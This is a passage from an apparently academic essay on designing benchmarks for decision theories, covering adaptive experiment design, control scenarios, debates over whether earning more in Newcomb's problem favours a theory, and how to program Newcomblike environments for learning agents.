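The same thing can happen with Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent might believe the predictor is guessing, while the researcher assumes that the agent trusts the predictor and errs 10% of the time. When the agent takes both boxes, the researcher's probability for CDT rises to 82%. According to the table of second trials, the best next step is to repeat Newcomb's problem. The agent takes both boxes again, and the probability rises to 98%, then to 99.7% after a third trial. If the alternatives are XOR blackmail and the transparent-box version, the adaptive rule will keep selecting Newcomb's problem as long as the agent keeps taking both boxes, and each repetition will make the researcher more confident in the wrong theory. A fixed plan that included XOR blackmail might have caught the mistake, because an EDT agent that trusted the blackmailer's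 record would have paid, whereas a CDT agent should not.

Recent work on questionnaires suggests that this matters more in long experiments. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) compares an adaptive method with a fixed set of questions for predicting people's other answers. On simulated users who matched the model, the adaptive method reduced prediction error fastest. On real users, it was best for up to about 15 questions. After that, the fixed set could predict better, because the adaptive method had chosen its questions based on misleading early answers.

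Sloman and colleagues suggest simulating the whole experiment with several different populations before running it, to check whether the analysis still finds the right model when its assumptions are wrong. Another option is to use some trials to estimate the parameters first. One earlier study of how people value delayed rewards used three-quarters of its trials for this. A decision-theory test could do so by asking the agent to bet on the predictor's forecasts before showing it any boxes. *Active Inference with People* (2026) recommends checking how well the model fits during data collection, while the experiment can still be changed. Sloman and colleagues also tried scoring scenarios by what they reveal about models and parameters together, but found no consistent benefit.

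A missing theory is harder to deal with, because no calculation over the listed theories can reveal it. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those theories, so one of them will look good even if all are false. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), the natural remedy is to enlarge the model. A simple way to do this is to add random choice as a fourth candidate. Suppose an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and then pays in XOR blackmail. With a 10% error rate, that pattern has a probability of 0.09 under CDT, 0.09 under EDT and 0.01 under FDT, but 0.25 under random choice. If all four were equally probable beforehand, random choice now has a probability of 57%. The agent may not be choosing at random, but the result is a reason to stop comparing the three theories and look at what the agent is doing.

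Valentin and colleagues add that a design should not be too narrow. A researcher can run several experiments that score well and differ from one another, rather than only the top-scoring one. This is expected to provide less information about the listed theories, but it makes the researcher more likely to notice an unlisted one. That tradeoff seems worthwhile given how the Stop-Go and bandit experiments turned out.

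### Control scenarios

In a control scenario, all the theories recommend the same option. Its expected information gain about CDT, EDT and FDT is zero, so an optimiser comparing only those three will never select it. Experiments still need controls, because an agent can one-box for reasons unrelated to decision theory. It might always pick the option listed first, misread the payoffs, or have learned that "one box" is the answer people give to this puzzle.

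Newcomb's problem has two convenient controls. In one, the agent knows that the predictor tosses a coin instead of forecasting. The predictor's accuracy is then 0.5, which is below the threshold for taking one box whenever the small prize is positive, so every theory recommends taking both boxes. In the other, the transparent box holds a bill for $1,000 that the agent must pay if it takes the box, so every theory recommends leaving it. An EDT agent takes both boxes in the coin-toss version and one box in the usual version. If an agent takes one box in both versions, it is not responding to the predictor, and its choice in the usual version is no evidence for EDT or FDT. Similarly, if an agent takes both boxes even when one holds a bill, its choice of both boxes in the usual version is no evidence for CDT.

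Controls also gain value under the formula once the list of candidates includes an agent they can detect. For example, a fourth candidate could be an agent that takes one box out of habit. If all four candidates are equally likely and make no errors, Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other three and the coin-toss control separates the habitual one-boxer from the other three, so each scenario yields 0.81 bits.

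The controls also let us estimate the error rate, which all the earlier calculations assumed. An agent that takes one box in 10 of 100 coin-toss trials errs about 10% of the time. For a CDT agent, this rate should also hold in Newcomb's problem, since it prefers two-boxing by $1,000 in both. For an EDT agent, the rate is probably too high, because the gap in expected payoff between its options is hundreds of times larger in Newcomb's problem. Experiments on people often screen for misunderstanding with questions instead. Such questions can show that an agent knows the rules, but only a control scenario shows whether it acts on them. Valentin and colleagues, for example, gave their participants five true-or-false questions about the bandit task and sent anyone who got one wrong back to the instructions.

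## Whether earning more in a scenario counts in a theory's favour

Expected information gain measures how well a scenario reveals which theory an agent follows, not which theory is better. To compare quality, a benchmark usually ranks agents by their total reward, which works only if better theories earn more. Few people would doubt that assumption in an ordinary bandit problem, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether it holds in Newcomb's problem, because causal theorists think the agents who leave with $1,000,000 chose badly.

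### The argument from riches

One-boxers have a taunt for two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, turn the taunt into an argument against CDT:

1. One-boxers do better on average in Newcomb problems than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. One-boxing is therefore the option that foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore tells anyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

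They conclude that one-boxing is rational. The word "foreseeably" matters because the causal theorist cannot blame bad luck when a CDT agent knows, before it chooses, that agents like it usually find the opaque box empty.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells objects to adding the premise that rational agents maximise expected return. Expected returns here are the expected values that EDT uses, so the premise assumes that EDT is right. Wells thinks the argument is better as an inference to the best explanation. In that form, the argument is that EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents, and the best explanation is that EDT gives better advice. A reader who concludes from a leaderboard that the top agent has the best theory makes the same inference, which fails if something else explains the scores.

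Causal decision theorists deny that earning more in Newcomb's problem counts in a theory's favour. David Lewis, a two-boxer, argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the agent's choice does not affect whether they get the million, because they take the box that may contain it either way. On this view, comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair, since most one-boxers face a full box and most two-boxers face an empty one.

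Wells illustrates the reply with a game called Bluecomb. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that the player has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Blue gets much richer than Green despite giving up $1,000 a month, and nobody would treat this as evidence for one-boxing. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, and fills the opaque box for anyone with a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. On this view, EDT agents are rich because they have the property, just as Blue is rich because of eye colour.

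The comparison is imperfect, because changing Green's decision theory would not change Green's eyes but might well change what a brain scan shows. Most of the dispute is about whether this difference matters.

A causal theorist can also argue from cases other than Newcomb's problem that being better off doesn't make an agent more rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who threatens to expose a man. Exposure would hurt the man more than paying, so he pays, and the blackmailer can foresee this. If the blackmailer knew the man was irrational enough to bring about his own exposure, blackmailing him would be pointless, and he would be better off.

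### Whether two-boxers had a chance at the million

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, uses a debate about free will to attack the causal reply. In one example, of a type that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, a neurosurgeon called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip can detect a pattern that always occurs before Jones decides to vote for McCain, but sometimes occurs without that decision following. If it does, Black makes Jones vote for Obama. In fact the pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black did nothing.

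Ahmed changes the example until it becomes Newcomb's problem. Jones now chooses between two buttons, O, which pays $1,000, and M, which pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that precedes pressing M, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Pressing M is like taking one box, and pressing O is like taking both. The pattern occurs about seven seconds before the choice, so the choice can't affect it, and O always pays $1,000 more than M would have. Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

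Nobody was stopping Jones from pressing M, so he could have pressed it. If Black's readiness to intervene removed the opportunity to vote for McCain, it equally removed any opportunity to press M without getting the million. Jones therefore had an opportunity to get the million.

A causal theorist can answer this argument by defining opportunity differently. On this definition, Jones's opportunities depend on what would have happened if he had pressed M while everything his choice does not cause, including the absence of the pattern, stayed the same. He would have got nothing, so he never had a chance at the million, though he did have a chance to vote for McCain in the original example. Ahmed accepts this and defends only the conditional claim that if Black removes the opportunity in the voting case, the causal reply fails in the money case. The argument therefore doesn't refute two-boxing,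 but it does show that "the two-boxer never had a chance" is true in one sense of "chance" and false in another.

A simulation can measure either sense. The programmer can replay the run with the same box contents but the other choice, or can change the agent so that it makes the other choice and have the predictor examine it again. Under the first method, a one-boxer gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Under the second, a two-boxer changed into a one-boxer usually gets nearly $1,000,000 more.

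### Scoring the money that a choice creates

Some causal theorists want to keep a link between rationality and money but measure success differently. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops one such measure through a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe's first attempts to give both players the same opportunities fail because a predictor that is reliable about one strategy may not be reliable about another in the same series of games. She then proposes comparing the wealth their choices create instead of the wealth they end up with. For example, someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly may still be richer than a good investor who inherited nothing.

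Chloe's score is the amount an agent received minus the amount the other option would have paid in the same circumstances, averaged over the circumstances the agent can expect given its choice. In Newcomb's problem a two-boxer scores +$1,000 and a one-boxer −$1,000, although the one-boxer can expect the higher total reward.

The two measures also disagree in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected X. A player who takes X averages $10 and would have made $10 more with Y. A player who takes Y makes $20 but would have averaged $90 with X, which is $70 more. Chloe recommends X because the player forgoes less money. Erica points out that a player who takes Y earns twice as much on average. Chloe replies that the predictor made more money available to Erica.

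Chloe's score is easy to program, because a simulator stores the contents of both envelopes. But a benchmark that used it would build in the causal theorist's view of what choices are for. Total reward isn't neutral either, since it includes money that the agent's choice did not cause.

### Varying acts or varying theories

Greene attributes the standoff to a disagreement about experimental design. In an experiment, the experimenter sets an independent variable and measures how a dependent variable, here the agent's wealth, responds. In Newcomb's problem the experimenter could set either the agent's act or its whole decision theory, and the results depend on which one is set.

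| What the experimenter compares | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of acts | Whatever the act does not cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Average returns that go with acts | Whatever the act gives no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| Effects of decision theories | Whatever the theory does not cause | One box | One box |

In Newcomb's problem, EDT corresponds to an observational study that records how much money people who make each choice tend to have. An experimenter who varies the agent's act keeps the forecast fixed, and finds that taking both boxes always adds $1,000. An experimenter who varies the agent's theory lets the forecast change too, because the predictor examines an agent that already has the theory. Agents with a one-boxing theory then tend to get the million, even if they can see the money before they choose.

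Greene favours comparing theories by how well agents do when they have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He argues that the agents who tend to do best should count as the most rational. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all make an agent poor, but it would be odd if rationality could too. Greene draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought people should judge rules of choice by their results. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, and players who pick at random win half the time. Real players do much better because most of them say "heads".

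This is a reason to prefer theory-level experiments, but it does not prove that they measure rationality. Greene says that a causal theorist can simply accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, but he rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards agents it expects to take one box, and whether taking one box is irrational is the question in dispute.

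Comparing theories makes sense for a programmer choosing which agent to deploy, because the programmer sets the agent's theory. According to Greene, however, the experiment should start when the agent can adopt a theory. If the forecast came before the agent existed, the experiment tests the process that generated the agent rather than the agent's own decision-making.

Greene also requires that the agent's beliefs be accurate. Nozick's original story describes only the agent's confidence in the predictor, which could be misplaced. Calculating how much one-boxers will earn therefore requires assuming that the confidence is justified. Greene's procedure is to write down what the agent believes, construct a situation in which those beliefs are true, and then calculate the average result for each act or theory. He also assumes unlimited computing power, except when studying how theories perform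 under practical limits.

This procedure counts against EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The smoker believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. In a population that matches her beliefs, the lesion is equally common whatever theory people follow, so agents who abstain lose the pleasure of smoking and get cancer just as often. A supporter of EDT who relies on its winnings in Newcomb's problem has to explain these losses. They could use the tickle defence, which holds that EDT agents would smoke after all.

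### The decision theory as a variable in the causal graph

Sjölander makes Greene's distinction precise by adding the agent's decision theory to the causal graph as a variable. His measure is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker gave everyone the same theory, for example through education. With s and L again standing for the small and large prizes, the average in Newcomb's problem is

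s · P(agent takes both boxes) + L · [1 − P(predictor expects both boxes)]

where both probabilities are those that hold after the policy-maker has set the theory. Suppose that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast when the policy-maker switches everyone from EDT to CDT. The switch gains s from the transparent box and loses Δ · L from the opaque one, so CDT earns more if

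Δ < s/L

With the usual prizes, s/L is 0.001, so EDT wins easily against a predictor that detects the change of theory, and loses by $1,000 against one that doesn't respond to it at all.

An EDT agent's choice to take one box also depends on s/L, but the agent compares this ratio with a correlation, namely how much more often the predictor predicts two-boxing for two-boxers than for one-boxers. This correlation can be strong even if Δ is zero. Suppose a predictor looks only at education, which almost perfectly matches the number of boxes people take in the existing population. An EDT agent that trusts this record takes one box. But if the policy-maker gives everyone EDT, the predictor still makes the same forecasts from their school records, and everyone earns $1,000 less than they would have with CDT. A simulation has the same problem if its predictor learned from an earlier set of agents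 and the programmer never updates it. A reported accuracy of 99% therefore doesn't settle which theory will earn more.

Sjölander proves that CDT never earns less than EDT by his measure if the beliefs each theory uses are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act. The smoking lesion satisfies the second condition, but Newcomb's problem violates it if the predictor can detect which theory the agent uses, because the theory then affects utility through the forecast as well as the act.

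He also proposes a rival, "personal decision theory", which tells agents to maximise their own utility instead of the population's average. Suppose that 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off not smoking, and that each gets a utility of 1 from the right choice and 0 from the wrong one. CDT agents, as Sjölander defines them, all smoke and average 0.6. Followers of the personal theory each choose what suits them and average 1. But the comparison assumes that these followers know exactly how smoking will affect them, while the CDT agents use only population averages. If a benchmark gave its agents such different information, their scores would partly reflect that difference and not just their decision theories.

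Sjölander's formula also shows that an agent that randomises can sometimes beat both CDT and EDT. Suppose the small prize is $500,000, the large one is $1,000,000, and the predictor expects an agent that takes both boxes with probability p to do so with probability p². Always taking one box earns $1,000,000 and always taking both earns $500,000, but taking both a quarter of the time earns $1,062,500 on average. A benchmark that includes only deterministic agents would not reveal this advantage.

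### Which scenarios are fair

A scenario designer can make any theory lose by punishing agents for following it. If a demon kills every CDT agent, the survivors' wealth is no evidence against CDT. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who get the real drug, making the placebo appear to work better. He rules out such cases by requiring scenarios to be "theory-extensional", meaning that the conditions for reward and punishment must not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the predictor rewards agents it expects to one-box, whatever reasoning leads them to do so.

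Soares and Benja Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, similarly consider a problem fair if, roughly, the payoff depends on what the agent does, or would do, and not on how it decides. This requirement seems to rule out more than Greene's condition does. The payoffs in Bluecomb refer to eye colour and not to any theory, so the game is theory-extensional, but two players who behave identically can get very different amounts. Sjölander uses a formal version of the requirement when he compares theories in Newcomb's problem. He assumes that if two theories make everyone choose the same act, the predictor must be equally likely to expect two-boxing from followers of either. That assumption would fail if, for example, followers of one theory were harder to predict.

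A programmer can test for this kind of fairness by writing two agents that always behave alike but reach their decisions differently. If their average rewards differ by more than chance would explain, the rewards depend on something other than behaviour.

Even when the scenarios are fair, the benchmark's designer must still decide what to score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely on the grounds that it obtains more utility. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill replies that this claim is too vague, and implausible once made precise. It could be about acts, agents or decision procedures, and the best procedure may not always select the best act.

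His example Bomb shows how much these can differ. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there if it expected the agent to take Left. The agent finds a note saying that the predictor expected Right, so the bomb is in Left. CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent will burn to death, because an agent whose decision procedure selects Left even after such a note will almost never receive one.

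MacAskill thinks this recommendation is clearly wrong, since the agent knows what will happen if it takes either box. But FDT's choice looks good when procedures are compared by their average payoffs. An agent that would take Left dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent that would take Right pays $100. Left has the better average unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. The payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour and the predictor's forecast of it, so Bomb appears to meet both Greene's condition and the fairness condition.

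If a programmer lets the predictor run normally, an FDT agent will almost certainly never burn in a billion runs, and the benchmark will record that it saved $100 each time. If each run instead begins with the agent reading the note, the FDT agent dies every time. Supporters of FDT can object that the predictor is no longer reliable in those runs, and MacAskill can reply that the agent in his example is in fact facing a bomb.

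### EDT agents that end up poorer

Causal theorists could make a stronger case against the argument from riches if EDT agents lost money in a game where everyone had the same opportunities. Wells claims to have found such a game, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks absurd because it doesn't affect the contents.

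A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take the box for free, it turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay, it turns the light off. In the other two cases, it tosses a coin. Before deciding about the box, the agent may look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

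Suppose the predictor is perfect. An EDT agent that sees the light on reasons that paying for the box would be evidence that it holds the cheque, because the light is never on when the predictor expects payment and the box holds the bill. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free gives only a 2/3 chance of the cheque and an expected gain of about $2,667, so the agent pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying gives a 1/3 chance of the cheque and an expected loss of about $3,667, so the agent pays in this case too.

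The EDT agent can foresee all this before it looks at the light. If it looked, it would pay $3,000 whatever the light showed and lose $2,000 on average. If it avoids the light, it will take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average, before subtracting the $2,000 fee. It therefore pays the fee and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent would do the same, because no output of its procedure changes the contents and paying always costs $3,000. The coin toss comes before the forecast, so every agent faces the cheque equally often. Wells concludes that EDT agents lose here because they choose badly.

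One objection is that the EDT agent loses only because it can't commit. If it could promise at the start to look at the light and then take the box for free, it would, and it would earn as much as the CDT agent. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't commit either and still does better, so the inability to commit can't explain the difference. A simulation of the game has to specify whether agents can commit, since the result depends on it.

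Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a single decision problem in which EDT agents have the same opportunities as CDT agents and end up poorer. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a different case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities and end up poorer. As Weatherson explains the reply, the agents' situations differ at the first stage because each expects to use its own theory at the second stage, which gives them different evidence about what they will do later.

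Weatherson doubts that Ahmed's objection helps. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent expects the opaque box to be empty and an EDT agent expects it to be full, because they expect to choose differently. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair too. This point about consistency seems right to me, but it defeats Ahmed's objection only by giving up the argument from riches altogether.

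### A payoff that reverses the ranking

Weatherson's own example avoids the dispute about what agents expect of themselves. It is the full version of the choice between Up and Down on which causal theorists disagree. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees the result but the predictor doesn't. The agent then announces Up or Down. The predictor has already forecast what the agent would announce for each result. It hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

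| Coin | Announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing, so every theory recommends Up. The theories differ only on tails. An agent that announces Down on tails reveals the result, so the predictor guesses tails, which pays 44. If the predictor expected Up on both results, it learns nothing from hearing Up and guesses at random, so Up on tails pays an average of (40 + 28) / 2 = 34.

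EDT compares these two figures and recommends Down. But the predictor can now also infer heads from Up, so the agent gets only 40 on heads. Its average over both results is (40 + 44) / 2 = 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up on tails, so the predictor always has to guess at random, and the average is

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

By the argument from riches, EDT is now the worse theory. Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply, because after tails all the agents have the same beliefs about what they would have done, and what the predictor expected, on heads. The result doesn't favour every version of CDT, because the versions that agree with EDT about tails also average 42.

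Weatherson then replaces the 400 with an unknown payoff x. The follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4, and the EDT agent still averages 42. The averages are equal when x is 60, and EDT earns more when x is lower. But x is a payoff for heads, where both agents announce Up as long as x is positive, and neither agent considers it when deciding what to do on tails. A designer can therefore reverse the ranking by changing x, without changing either agent's choices.

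The reversal happens because what an agent usually does on tails affects how much the predictor learns on heads. EDT and Gallow's theory evaluate the choice on tails by its prospects at that point, but total reward depends on the whole policy. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches. He doesn't extend this conclusion to theories such as FDT, which evaluate policies. An FDT agent would announce Up on tails when x is above 60 and Down when x is below 60, and so earn the higher average in both cases.

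### The mix of scenarios needs its own justification

In a benchmark with several scenarios, which theory earns more also depends on how often each scenario is run and how its rewards are scaled. Suppose a benchmark contains only Newcomb's problem, with a 99% accurate predictor, and Newcomb Coin Toss. EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT in an average run of Newcomb's problem and $2,000 less in an average run of Newcomb Coin Toss. EDT therefore earns more in total if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 0.2% of the runs. If the designer cuts the large prize to $2,000, both agents still choose as before, but EDT's lead in Newcomb's problem shrinks to $960. EDT then earns more in total only if that problem makes up more than about 68% of the runs. If the designer instead rescales each scenario so that the better agent gets 1 point and the worse one gets 0, EDT scores higher only if Newcomb's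 problem makes up more than half of the runs.

None of these designs is obviously the right one. The ranking in the trap bandit, discussed below with the agents built from a formal theory, also reverses depending on the mix of worlds.

The best justification for a mix of scenarios is knowledge of where the agent will operate. A designer who knows how often the agent will deal with accurate predictors, and how much money will be at stake, can weight the scenarios to match. Greene suggests a similar approach for agents with practical limits. The experimenter specifies the problems, the agents' abilities and the time available, and then compares weighted averages of success. Without such knowledge, a designer should report the scenarios separately and show how the ranking changes with the weights. Fixing the weights before seeing any results also helps, but this prevents only deliberate tuning,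 and a mix chosen in advance can still be arbitrary.

Weights would not matter if one theory earned at least as much as its rivals in every scenario. Greene suspects that no theory can do this across all the scenarios his conditions allow. Among the scenarios considered here, FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem, in Newcomb Coin Toss and in Weatherson's game, provided each run begins before the forecast and the predictor models the agent's procedure. If the designer adds runs that begin with two full transparent boxes already in front of the agent, FDT forgoes $1,000 in each.

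## Turning a thought experiment into a runnable environment

To run any of these scenarios, a programmer has to write a function that returns the agent's reward, but the thought experiments don't specify the function's inputs. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a learning agent's environment, the inputs are the current state and the agent's action. A predictor needs more information than that, and the information the programmer gives it can determine whether CDT and EDT disagree.

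### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal version of a policy-dependent environment, the Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, actions, a discount factor for future rewards, a transition function and a reward function, but the last two also take the agent's whole policy as an input. Both functions must be defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so one can work out what an agent that always takes one box would have received from taking both.

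With only one state, the process is a bandit. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. Let q be the probability that the policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability q, independently of the action that the agent then draws from its policy. The average rewards are

One box: q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q

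Both boxes: q × 15 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 + 10q

Two-boxing therefore pays 5 more for any fixed policy. The value of the policy itself is the average of the two arms, weighted by how often the agent uses each:

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q

The agent's reward rises from 5 when it never takes one box to 10 when it always does. The best policy is to take one box every time, even though taking both would still give a higher reward under that policy. The causal theorist's argument and the one-boxer's argument both hold in this environment.

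The formalism also affects how to compute regret, which requires the reward of the best policy. Programmers usually find that policy with Bellman's optimality equation, which assumes that the best policy always takes the action with the highest value. In the Newcomb bandit, the best policy earns 10 while the action it avoids has a value of 15, so the equation fails and the programmer has to compare whole policies instead.

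### A predictor that forecasts the action

In most versions of the story, a predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy. The easiest way to program this is to let the agent act first and then fill the opaque box to match the action 99% of the time. With the same prizes, one-boxing pays 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.1.

Neither figure depends on q, so this is an ordinary bandit with one good arm and one bad arm, and it no longer poses the original puzzle. Bell and colleagues note that the fixed-accuracy version reduces to a Markov decision process if the agent can't randomise unpredictably. A CDT agent that knows how this program works also takes one box, because its action causally affects the contents, so one-boxing here is not evidence against CDT.

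The programmer can restore the disagreement by filling the box before the agent acts. The program runs a copy of the agent with the same random numbers, uses the copy's action as its forecast, and reverses that forecast 1% of the time. The average rewards are still 9.9 and 5.1, so a learner that sees only its actions and rewards can't distinguish this program from the previous one. But the real agent's action no longer affects the box's contents, so a CDT agent with the correct causal graph takes both boxes.

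Everitt and colleagues describe a general form of this sensitivity. In their model, a hidden state exists before the agent acts, and CDT holds it fixed. A modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to the chance events that follow an action without changing the probability of any action or observation. This can change CDT's recommendations but not EDT's. If there is only one possible hidden state, CDT gives the same recommendations as the version of EDT that conditions on the next action. Everitt and colleagues consider where to put the uncertainty an open question.

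### Agents that randomise

A programmer also has to decide what the predictor does if the agent chooses at random. Suppose that the predictor can read q but can't foresee the draw, and let f(q) be the probability that it fills the opaque box. Every such policy has the value

10 × f(q) + 5 × (1 − q)

The first term is the payoff from the opaque box, which the agent always takes, and the second is the payoff from the transparent box, which it takes only when it two-boxes. The table compares several rules for filling the opaque box.

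| When the predictor fills the box | Best policy | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| With probability q | Always take one box | 10 |
| Only if the agent is certain to take one box | Always take one box | 10 |
| If at least two of three sampled copies take one box | Take one box 91% of the time | 10.22 |
| If q is at least 1/2 | Take one box exactly half the time | 12.5 |

Nozick's original paper used the second rule, which leaves the box empty if the agent randomises. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers this restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever the agent's reasoning involves logarithms. Bell and colleagues' bandit uses the first rule, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also proposed. This rule preserves the conflict between CDT and EDT, but it makes the predictor's accuracy vary with q. If q is 1/2, the forecast matches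 the action only half the time.

The last two rules reward an agent for being only somewhat likely to take one box. A benchmark that used them would favour agents that can randomise, whatever theory they follow. Another drawback of the fourth rule is that a tiny change in the policy can empty the box. If the programmer changes "at least 1/2" to "more than 1/2", no best policy exists, because an agent can always do slightly better by moving q closer to 1/2. Bell and colleagues mostly avoid such jumps by assuming that rewards vary continuously with the policy. They point out that this holds whenever the predictor estimates the policy by sampling from it, as in the third rule.

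Death in Damascus changes even more. In Bell and colleagues' version, the man gets 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and fleeing carries no penalty. Death knows the man's policy and draws a city from it, but can't foresee which city the man himself will draw. If the man always stays or always flees, he dies. If he picks each city with probability 1/2, he survives half the time and gets 5 on average. This is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, so a theory that compares whole policies and a version of CDT that requires ratifiable policies both recommend it.

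Randomising causes a separate problem for EDT. Neal imagines that half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee individual choices, expects one-boxing from the first group and two-boxing from the second, and is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the box is full, so their eventual act gives no further evidence about the contents. For the same reason, an EDT agent that knows its own q and conditions only on its act will take both boxes in Bell and colleagues' bandit. To get EDT's usual recommendation of one-boxing, the programmer has to make the agent uncertain of its policy or have it treat the choice of policy as evidence.

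### What the agent knows

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem, and several concern what participants know. They must know the rules and the predictor's accuracy. Nothing else they know should change the probability they assign to the forecast being right, given their choice.

An agent that knows the rules of the Newcomb bandit can derive the value 5 + 5q before its first trial. An agent that has to learn from its own rewards will see only that two-boxing yields 5 more, as long as its policy stays roughly the same. Testing the second agent therefore tests how it learns as well as how it decides.

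Telling the agent too much also spoils the test. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. A programmer who lets the agent see the predictor's inputs and its rule creates the same situation.

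What the agent is told should also be true. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who had taken one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. 65% of the participants took one box. The result shows how people respond to a claim about accuracy, but the experiment could not compare the earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, because the contents of the box did not depend on any forecast.

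### One trial or many

Neal requires that participants care only about the money from a single trial. Repetition can remove the disagreement between the theories. Suppose the agent plays many rounds and the predictor expects it to repeat its last choice. Taking one box now forgoes 5 but causes the predictor to put 10 in the opaque box next round. If the agent values next round's reward at γ times this round's, CDT recommends taking one box whenever γ is above 0.5, because 10γ is then more than 5. CDT's usual argument for two-boxing applies only in the final round. This game is another ordinary Markov decision process, with the last choice as its state.

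Learning agents need many trials, so they can't satisfy Neal's condition literally. A programmer can come close by basing each prediction on the agent's current policy instead of its past choices, and by setting the discount factor γ to zero, as Bell and colleagues normally do for bandits. The agent then has no reason to take one box now to influence a later prediction, but it can still learn from its earlier rewards.

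### How a predictor could be accurate

Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor for Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers have dismissed as science fiction, needs only ordinary statistics. The predictor can sort people into categories, such as those who have taken a philosophy course and those who haven't, and record how often each group takes one box.

In one of his examples, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice of a person's group is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalise these figures at 77% by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

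Reporting only the overall accuracy would hide an important difference. In this population, a predictor that expected everyone to take both boxes would be right 85% of the time, yet the box would always be empty and EDT would recommend taking both. If a₁ is the accuracy for one-boxers and a₂ the accuracy for two-boxers, and s and L are again the small and large prizes, EDT recommends one box only if

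a₁ + a₂ > 1 + s/L

With the usual prizes, the sum must be above 1.001. It is exactly 1 for the predictor that always predicts two-boxing and 1.63 for the one that predicts each group's majority choice.

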